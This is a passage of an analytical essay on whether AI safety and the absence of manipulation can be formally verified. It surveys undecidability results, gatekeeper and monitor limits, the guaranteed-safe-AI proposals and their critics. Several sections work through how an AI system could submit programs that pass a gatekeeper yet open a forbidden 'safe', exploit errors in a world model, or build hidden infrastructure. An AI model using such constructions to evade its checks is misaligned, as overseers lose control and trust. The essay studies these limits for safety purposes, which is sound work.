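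When $G$ runs on its own text, it loops if $D(G, G)$ is "halts" and stops if $D(G, G)$ is "runs forever". $D$ is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough, and the number of steps it took is evidence that others can check. But if it hasn't stopped after a million steps, it may still stop later. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of programs that stop is confirmable, but the set of programs that run forever is not. If it were, someone could solve the halting problem by alternating between the two procedures on any program until one of them accepted it.

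People can still prove that many particular programs never stop, such as one that only adds 1 to a number over and over. Turing's result rules out only a method that works for all programs.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. His theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, and these are usually easy to answer.

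The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding any such property. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, and let $q$ be a program that lacks it. (If the do-nothing program lacks the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Given any program $M$ and input $w$, we can build a new program that silently runs $M$ on $w$ and, if $M$ stops, then behaves exactly like $q$. If $M$ never stops, the new program does nothing forever, so it has the property. If $M$ stops, the new program behaves like $q$, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore also decide whether $M$ stops on $w$.

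### A program that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

Pérez-Acle applies this to an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, another program that decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper may read the code, and the only rule is never to open a safe. The assistant submits a program $p_{M,w}$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ with no outside effect and then, if $M$ stops, opens the safe. So

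$$p_{M,w} \text{ is safe} \iff M \text{ never stops on } w.$$

A gatekeeper that classified all these programs correctly would solve the halting problem. The construction comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), where the last step is harming humans instead of opening a safe.

The code can be short and clear. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program passes any test that anyone could feasibly run. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opens the safe at step 1,001.

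### What evidence can confirm

A gatekeeper might keep two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and require each entry to have evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether both rulebooks could be complete for three kinds of rule: a prohibition, a confidentiality rule and a rule about responding to requests. In the table, "no" means that no rulebook can cover every program of that kind, though it may cover many.

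| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first $T$ steps | Yes, at a cost close to $T$ | Yes, at a cost close to $T$ |

An observer can confirm that a program opens a safe by seeing it open, but cannot rule this out just because the safe is still closed. Confidentiality is harder to check because even a leak can be impossible to confirm. For example, a program might publish a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, first run $M$ and publish a 0 only if $M$ stops. If $M$ never stops, the report stays empty when the secret is 1, so a reader can tell the secrets apart. Confirming this leak requires confirming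 that $M$ never stops, and an observer cannot tell a report that will stay empty from one that is late.

The same is true of responses. A program that runs $M$ before answering anyone breaks the rule only if $M$ never stops. A second program could answer the $n$th request unless $M$ stops within $n$ steps. This second program obeys the rule only if $M$ never stops, which no number of answered requests can prove.

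Pérez-Acle proves a general result that covers these cases. Evidence can confirm every member of a category of behaviour only if, for each member, some finite record shows that it belongs to the category, whatever the program does later. He therefore advises writing rules that programs satisfy by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting.

Longer rulebooks do not solve the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for evidence, under that rulebook, that it is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the evidence and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. It is longer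 than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence by a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each added fewer than 950 characters to the checking code.

### Time limits

Real computers have finite memory, and their operators impose time limits. If only the first $T$ steps matter, a gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for $T$ steps in an isolated environment. The gatekeeper might hope to decide faster by reading the code instead.

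Suppose a gatekeeper must predict whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within $T$ steps. An adversary can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper reaches a verdict well before the time limit, the program has time to make that verdict wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend close to $T$ steps on this program, so it cannot always be much quicker than running the program. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against such programs, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the full period was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

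Limiting programs to finite memory doesn't solve the problem either. A gatekeeper that correctly classifies all programs with $m$ bits of memory needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some of them. It also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

### Random programs and hostile ones

These proofs rely on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. To see how often ordinary programs defeat it too, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

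Longer tests did not remove the errors about confidentiality. Every test of 64 steps or more wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. All the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps came from programs that publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report is ahead of the other wherever the test stops.

Few random programs therefore misbehave only after the test ends, but an AI system does not write programs at random. If it scores higher whenever the gatekeeper admits its work, it has an incentive to find one of these rare programs. Randomising the gatekeeper doesn't help. Pérez-Acle proves that if a procedure using coin flips were right with probability at least two thirds on every program, it could be converted into one that is always right, which is impossible. A low error rate is possible only on average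 over some population of programs, and an adversary can choose programs from outside that population.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let $P$ be the permitted programs and $O$ the ones it is obliged to admit. It needs only a checkable set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Such a set is easy to find if the obligations cover only programs of some simple, recognisable form. The Linux kernel uses a verifier like this for small extension programs, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe.

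This approach makes hard-to-verify programs useless to an adversary, because the gatekeeper rejects any program it cannot verify as safe. But it also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite models with the crudest possible list, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list would admit more, but if the programs can perform any computation, every such list omits infinitely many safe ones.

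### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, applies similar reasoning to neural networks. The paper considers three properties that a verification procedure should have:

- Soundness means that it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality means that it certifies every aligned system, and that its certificates cover every possible input.
- Tractability means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

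Agarwal argues that a developer can achieve any two of these together, but not all three. For example, one who gives up generality can verify a network over a limited range of inputs, and one who gives up soundness can use a learned score.

The paper offers three arguments, each meant to show that a different pair of properties excludes the third. The three conclusions are logically equivalent, since each means that no procedure has all three properties. One valid argument is therefore enough, and only one of the three holds up well.

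The argument that holds up is about computing time. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can simulate any program if they have unlimited numerical precision or unlimited steps of written reasoning, and Rice's theorem applies to them under those conditions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a newer result that verifying simple properties of one restricted kind of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He stresses that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

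Agarwal's argument about internal structure is much weaker. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal's first theorem extends this to alignment. According to the theorem, for any alignment objective that requires good behaviour in new conditions, there are two systems with identical outputs on all inputs, one better aligned than the other. A sound verifier supposedly must give both the same verdict, and so be wrong about one of them.

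Most of the evidence for this theorem concerns systems that agree only on some inputs. In one experiment, researchers trained game-playing agents on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. The agents learned to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. They matched a coin-seeking agent in training but behaved differently once the coin moved. Other examples include models that score equally well on test data and then diverge in use, and systems whose hidden goals happen to fit their training data.

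Agarwal also cites research on networks that compute the same outputs by different internal steps. If two networks' outputs match on all inputs, they will also match under new conditions, since those are just further inputs. Further training might make the networks diverge, but the theorem is about fixed systems.

Two of the trilemma's conditions also contradict each other. One requires alignment to depend only on what a system computes, and the other requires alignment to differ between systems that compute the same thing. No definition of alignment meets both, so the theorem as stated never applies. The argument about computing time still works without the second condition.

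The remaining argument is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it hasn't examined. This is true of testing, but a verifier can also read a network's weights, which would differ between the two systems. The proof about the sorting program, for example, covered every list without running the program on any of them.

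No procedure is sound, fast and complete for all networks, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems. Agarwal accepts that a verifier can avoid this limit by rejecting some aligned systems, as the Linux verifier rejects some safe programs. A developer who wants one certified system may find that acceptable.

### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude more broadly from the halting problem that people cannot contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Roman Yampolskiy shares their pessimism about containment but notes in his survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that they prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

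This is the main objection of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers need to verify only the program they intend to run, and they can write it to be easy to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this. They assume a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, since we would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They argue that restricting it to verifiable programs would make it useless for such problems. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose.

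CSER has the stronger logical argument. An AI could even run arbitrary programs safely if it ran them in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. But CSER concedes that, in practice, complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) turns this reply into a design method. It proposes starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody has to verify arbitrary systems.

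Melo and colleagues begin with machines that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary feed-forward network is one, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. But a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has $2^{8000}$ possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits. They therefore prefer to filter the network's outputs. A judge function $J(i, o)$ checks each output $o$ for input $i$, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output of the whole system passes the judge, whatever the network produces.

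Loops can break this guarantee. An agent that keeps calling a language model until it finishes a task may never finish, and then the judge never receives a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Nayebi's guarantees for corrigible agents also cover only a finite horizon. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the system to stop makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. With a bad judge, the same construction would produce a provably misaligned system.

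In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a similar problem arises even if machines are finite. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. It may be possible to check one finite machine, but no general method can certify a property across all of them, and an AI that rewrites itself might become any of them. He also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will stay safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

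This conclusion does not follow for individual systems. Suppose that version $k$ of a program prints the number $k$ and then replaces itself with version $k+1$. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can still prove that no version opens a safe. This program is not a general intelligence, but the same approach could work for one if it adopted a new version only when that version came with a proof of safety. The AI would then have to reject any improvement that could not be proved safe, which supports Gumbau Mezquita's view that such restrictions make a system less general.

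A more practical objection is that developers do not build today's AI systems from proven parts. They choose an architecture, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read as ordinary code. An engineer can prove something about a sorting program by finding an invariant in its few lines, but there is no obvious place to look for one in a trained network. Developers usually train a model first and try to interpret it afterwards. Melo and colleagues want to reverse that order, but they leave building a language model this way to future work.

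Engineers can still design what surrounds a trained network, including the filter, the time limit and the tools the network may use. They might prove that no message reaches a user without the judge's approval. But the closest existing system that Melo and colleagues mention, Constitutional Classifiers, uses trained models as judges, and a proof about the filter would not show that such a model judges messages correctly.

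### Why a definition of manipulation is a separate problem

All these theorems assume that the rule has already been defined. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm". The machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe has a predefined operation called HarmHumans(), and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the judge. The theorems would therefore still apply if someone found a True Name for manipulation, and they are not evidence that none exists. Großmann also argues separately that alignment has no settled definition and that, even with one, nobody could guarantee it in general.

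Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove a limit on the definition as well. He treats the truth about harm as a random variable $O$ and the AI's specification as $I$, and derives

$$I(O; I) < H(O),$$

which means that the specification always carries less information than the full concept contains. But mutual information can never exceed $H(O)$, so the only substantial claim is that the two are never equal. Young gets this from the premise that harm is an ambiguous concept external to the system. Someone who expects to find a True Name would reject that premise, so the theorem will not persuade them.

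Even so, the theory of computation is useful for comparing definitions of manipulation. If a definition lists particular acts, such as claiming that a failed booking succeeded, a finite record can confirm a violation. A definition that compares what the person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing is more like the confidentiality rule, because it compares two runs and only one takes place. Someone could still check it by simulating both runs, given a deadline and a model of the person that a computer can run. A definition based on what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection has no deadline, so even a clear case of manipulation might be impossible to confirm.

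The filter that Melo and colleagues propose has a related difficulty because its judge examines one output at a time. A companion chatbot could make someone dependent over several months without sending a single objectionable message. To detect this, the judge would need the whole history and some way to predict its effect on the user.

Klenk's definition instead depends on why a system chose its words. Rice's theorem covers only what programs do, so it would not apply directly, but a verifier would still have to work out the system's aims from its internal workings.

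## Whether a proof about a model binds the world

The proof about the sorting program does not cover memory chips or power supplies, because its world model leaves them out. This omission rarely matters for sorting numbers. But an AI that talks to people affects the world mainly through what those people then believe and do, so a proof that it does not manipulate them needs a world model that includes people. The two best-known proposals for proving AI safe deal with this in different ways, and critics say neither can succeed.

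### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task, because no AI, however intelligent, can do something that is provably impossible. Under their plan, computer chips would run software only if it came with a proof that it meets its specification. Drones, laboratory machines and other sensitive devices would contain tamper-resistant hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before the device takes it. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI would write the code and the proofs, but not the short program that checks the proofs.

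They do not expect anyone to verify large neural networks, which they consider too messy. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would then translate what the networks had learned into ordinary code that a machine can verify.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA, spreads the virus by drone and publicises the attack with social media bots. Provably safe infrastructure would stop the group at every stage. The design software would produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and the bots would fail a check for human users.

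Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires proof. The theorem implies that any statement true in every structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, some violation of it must be possible, and a capable adversary may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a system whose safety nobody can prove, but a system with a proof may still be unsafe, because the axioms may describe the physical device wrongly. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such descriptions as an open challenge.

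They expect AGIs to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they propose limiting what a manipulated person can do. For example, secure hardware could enforce the conditions for launching a nuclear weapon, so that persuading a few officers would not be enough. That would protect everyone from the officers' mistakes, but it would not help a user whom a companion chatbot has made dependent. They answer the objection that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans" by arguing that properties which are easy to specify, such as secure logins, would already greatly improve safety.

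### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification within the model. The first two have the form

$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O \times S)\big), \qquad \psi: \Pi \times M \to [0,1].$$

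Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions, $O$ its possible observations, $\Pi$ the possible policies and $M$ the possible world models. For each state and action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the world's next state. The specification $\psi$ gives each policy a number between 0 and 1 within a given model, such as the probability that someone comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if it is in a permitted range.

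The verifier needs a world model because harm happens in the world. Without one, it can only prove which outputs follow from which inputs. The model gives a set of distributions because its builders often don't know the odds. They can include every distribution they consider possible, and the verifier has to check them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of each scale and one level in between.

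| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
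| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, at which testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested. One system can combine different levels. Engineers might model its sensors very rigorously and its effects on society much less so. A guarantee against manipulation would depend mainly on the less rigorous model.

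They also doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate, easily interpreted model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest instead giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which will occur, and requiring the specification to hold for every one.

One of their own examples, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, is close to manipulation. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the listener's life, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone must find out what a neural network believes. They present this as an unsolved difficulty, and add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

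### The British programme

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The 2024 plan was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

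The programme has also changed its technical work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI systems, because general models were improving so fast that he expected most of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. According to the programme's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general chatbot, but the plan relied on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false.

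The programme now has £59 million and will run until the end of 2027, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as an adviser. It is building tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and models, and it has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Its list of possible later applications includes power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, but not chatbots or anything to do with persuasion. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of politics, so the change is not evidence that world models fail. But the programme no longer tests whether world models can work for systems that deal with people.

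### What the Mars lander's proof covered

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, predicted that they would run into five limits in the near term:

1. Researchers will not get strong proofs about how AI behaves in the physical world, only about rough approximations of it over short periods.
2. They will not get strong proofs about threats that are hard to model, which include most of the serious ones.
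3. They will not have the data about starting conditions that accurate models need.
4. AI will not be able to remove these obstacles until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. Any proof about a physical machine will require intensive and continuous inspection of that machine.

Dickson's example of a successful proof concerns the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the physical descent, or a short circuit or faulty transistor in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which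 is a useful improvement but far from a guaranteed landing. Makers of self-driving cars likewise verify parts of their software against a simplified model of the road, but none offers a proof that the car will not crash.

Dickson adds that proofs about physical outcomes would be worth so much money that examples should already exist if they were practical. Omohundro agrees that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but expects better AI tools and more dangerous adversaries to change this soon. The nearest thing to a counterexample is an American military research programme, cited by Ammann, in which verified software withstood long attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Here too the proof was about the software, and it took testing to show that the machines around it did not undermine the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note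 that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Dickson also says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules to reason from. Omohundro replies that physics does, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, had earlier worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a specification can require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

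But knowing the fundamental laws does not give engineers the models they need. One commenter pointed out that engineers mostly rely on measurements at the scale they work at, and that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Another commenter defended Omohundro, arguing that a computer with unlimited power could calculate water's freezing point from the known laws, but called this a narrow point and said they probably agreed with the critics about formal verification. The laws of physics help even less with manipulation, since nobody predicts how a person will react to a sentence by calculating the motion of particles.

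### DNA and the size of the claim

Dickson illustrates the problem of complexity with DNA synthesis. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's initial state. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says that demanding provably safe DNA amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

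One commenter complained that Dickson was attacking a broader claim than the advocates had made. Dalrymple and colleagues write of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and such a machine could check each order against a list without anyone simulating a body. The complaint is partly fair, but both papers also make the broader claim. Tegmark and Omohundro require designs to be provably safe for humans, and a worked example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the system to reject any sequence that could be used to damage health. That example asks only for proof that the risk is below a cautious limit, which is easier than proving there is none, but the proof still needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

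The narrow version can be proved because it covers only known dangers. A machine with a list of forbidden pathogens would still make a dangerous new one. Likewise, a chatbot that provably never sends any message on a list of known manipulative messages could still send manipulative messages that aren't on the list.

### Unknown listeners and misleading truths

Dickson considers misinformation from chatbots even harder to model than dangerous DNA. Nobody knows in advance where a chatbot's answer will go. The user might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers of a world model would not know which parts of the world, or which people's minds, to include.

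Developers could respond by limiting the guarantee to the person in the conversation. Most of the manipulation described so far, such as encouraging a user's addiction or talking someone out of a booking, affects that person. Developers would no longer have to account for unknown readers, but they would still be uncertain about the user. A world model based on the average user would have missed the harm that Williams and colleagues found among 2% of their simulated users.

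Dickson also points out that accurate statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when they appear out of context. Whether they do depends on the audience. Suppose researchers have tested a drug in ten trials, and it worked in two. If a chatbot accurately describes only those two, a user who assumes there were no others will conclude that the drug works, while a user who knows about all ten may become suspicious. To determine whether the description misleads, the verifier therefore needs a model of what each listener already believes and what they will infer.

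That model also needs accurate data about its starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, since this depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow for the uncertainty. For a chatbot, these facts include what the user believes, wants and fears, and the chatbot gets this information mostly from what the user chooses to write.

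### Whether the proof describes this machine

Someone with a valid proof must still check that it describes the machine they are using. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesiser could contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and that checking every wire would mean taking it apart. A chatbot's user cannot inspect the machine at all, and the company might publish a proof about one system and run another.

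Ammann treats this as an open problem and says work on zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and supply chains could help. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs would let parties who distrust each other verify each other's AI systems, as nuclear treaties let states verify each other's nuclear activities. Those treaties depend heavily on inspectors, which fits Dickson's view that proofs will need inspections too. The difficulty is practical and applies to every kind of safety evidence, since a company could also publish test results for one system and run another.

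### Harmless requests that break something elsewhere

A commenter who supports proof-carrying code gave an example of a property that seems beyond it: that a program will never damage a database on another computer. People can already prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and may soon be able to prove that a program does everything its designers intended. But suppose an old version of the database software has an undiscovered bug, and a certain sequence of ordinary requests triggers it. The requests look harmless both individually and as a sequence.

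The two kinds of property have different forms. "The program behaves as designed" means

$$\forall x:\ \varphi(x, P(x)),$$

where $P(x)$ is what the program $P$ does on input $x$ and $\varphi$ is the statement of what it should do. "The program harms nothing outside" means

$$\forall x\ \forall E \in \mathcal{E}:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Damage}(E, P(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ contains every outside system that the program could affect. To prove the first, a verifier needs the program and a description of its task. To prove the second, it also needs an accurate description of every system in $\mathcal{E}$, including bugs that the owners of those systems don't know about, and a definition of damage for each. If the world model contains the database as its designers intended it to work, the bug is missing from the model. The proof will then go through, and the real database will still crash.

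A program that never contacts anything outside would satisfy the second property but be of little use. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as proving that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification", which is the first kind of property.

Absence of manipulation is the second kind of property, with people as the outside systems. Anyone can at least copy the database software and study it. The commenter expected biology to be a far harder case, and people are harder still. A person's equivalent of the hidden bug is a weakness they may not know they have. "Your father would have been proud of you" is a kind remark to most people, but it might persuade someone in mourning to sign a contract.

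### Protecting the infrastructure instead

When another commenter asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. In the database example, engineers can prove that the database has no such bug, rather than that no AI will trigger it. They have the database's code, so this is the easier kind of property to prove. The method is also becoming practical. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

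Omohundro's list of what needs protecting also includes social mechanisms, which must not be "vulnerable to manipulative interactions". Engineers cannot make people meet a specification, but they can change what people are able to do alone. A bank could require two employees to approve every large payment and prove that its software never releases the money with only one approval. An AI could not then get a large payment released by manipulating a single employee. This limits one consequence of manipulation without requiring a definition of manipulation. It does not help with decisions that properly belong to one person, such as whether to take a drug or whom to vote for.

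The same commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this might be a huge problem. He envisages a final state in which every AI runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous.

### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, raises two further objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that neural networks are too large to verify. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A verifier could simplify the problem by treating the parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round numbers, so the conclusions might not apply to the actual network.

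This is an argument against proofs about the network itself, but neither proposal requires them. Dalrymple and colleagues would let an unverified network propose actions and have the verifier check each one. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers will keep using networks for those tasks, which presumably include conversation. He also rejects building only tools that give answers, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out its answers.

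His other objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because the AI's makers now have to show that the model matches reality instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory, though still inexact, later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

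Dickson would call such figures estimates rather than guarantees. There is something in between, since a proof can include an allowance for errors in the model. If a policy provably meets its specification within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

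With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 90%, but over 1,000 steps it falls to 37%. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. That is demanding, but it may be achievable for a machine with well-understood parts.

The formula is valid only if the error rate holds for the steps the AI actually takes. An optimising system may favour plans that pass only because the model is wrong about them, just as it may exploit small errors in a definition of manipulation. An error rate measured on ordinary behaviour could then be much too low, even if the definition is perfect.

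To catch such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and switching to a simpler backup system if the two differ. This could work well for a self-driving car, because its sensors detect an unexpected skid at once. It would work less well for a chatbot whose main evidence about its users is what they tell it, because someone who has been successfully manipulated may report being happy.

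### What a world model would need to bound manipulation

Suppose that developers want to prove only that manipulation is unlikely. One way to write this is

$$\max_{T \in \mathcal{U}}\ \Pr_{T,\pi}\big[\text{manipulation within } H \text{ steps}\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $H$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability. Each $T$ is one possible account of how people respond to what the AI does, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of accounts that the developers cannot rule out. The world model would have to contain at least the following:

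- the people whom the AI's messages may reach
- what those people believe and want at the start, or a range that includes it
- how each message could change those beliefs and desires, including over many conversations
- what would have happened without the AI, if the definition of manipulation depends on a comparison
- whatever facts about an influence make it illegitimate

$\mathcal{U}$ is difficult to choose. If it includes every conceivable response, any sentence might make someone do anything, so only a silent AI passes. If it includes only typical responses, the proof doesn't cover unusual people, who may be the easiest to manipulate.

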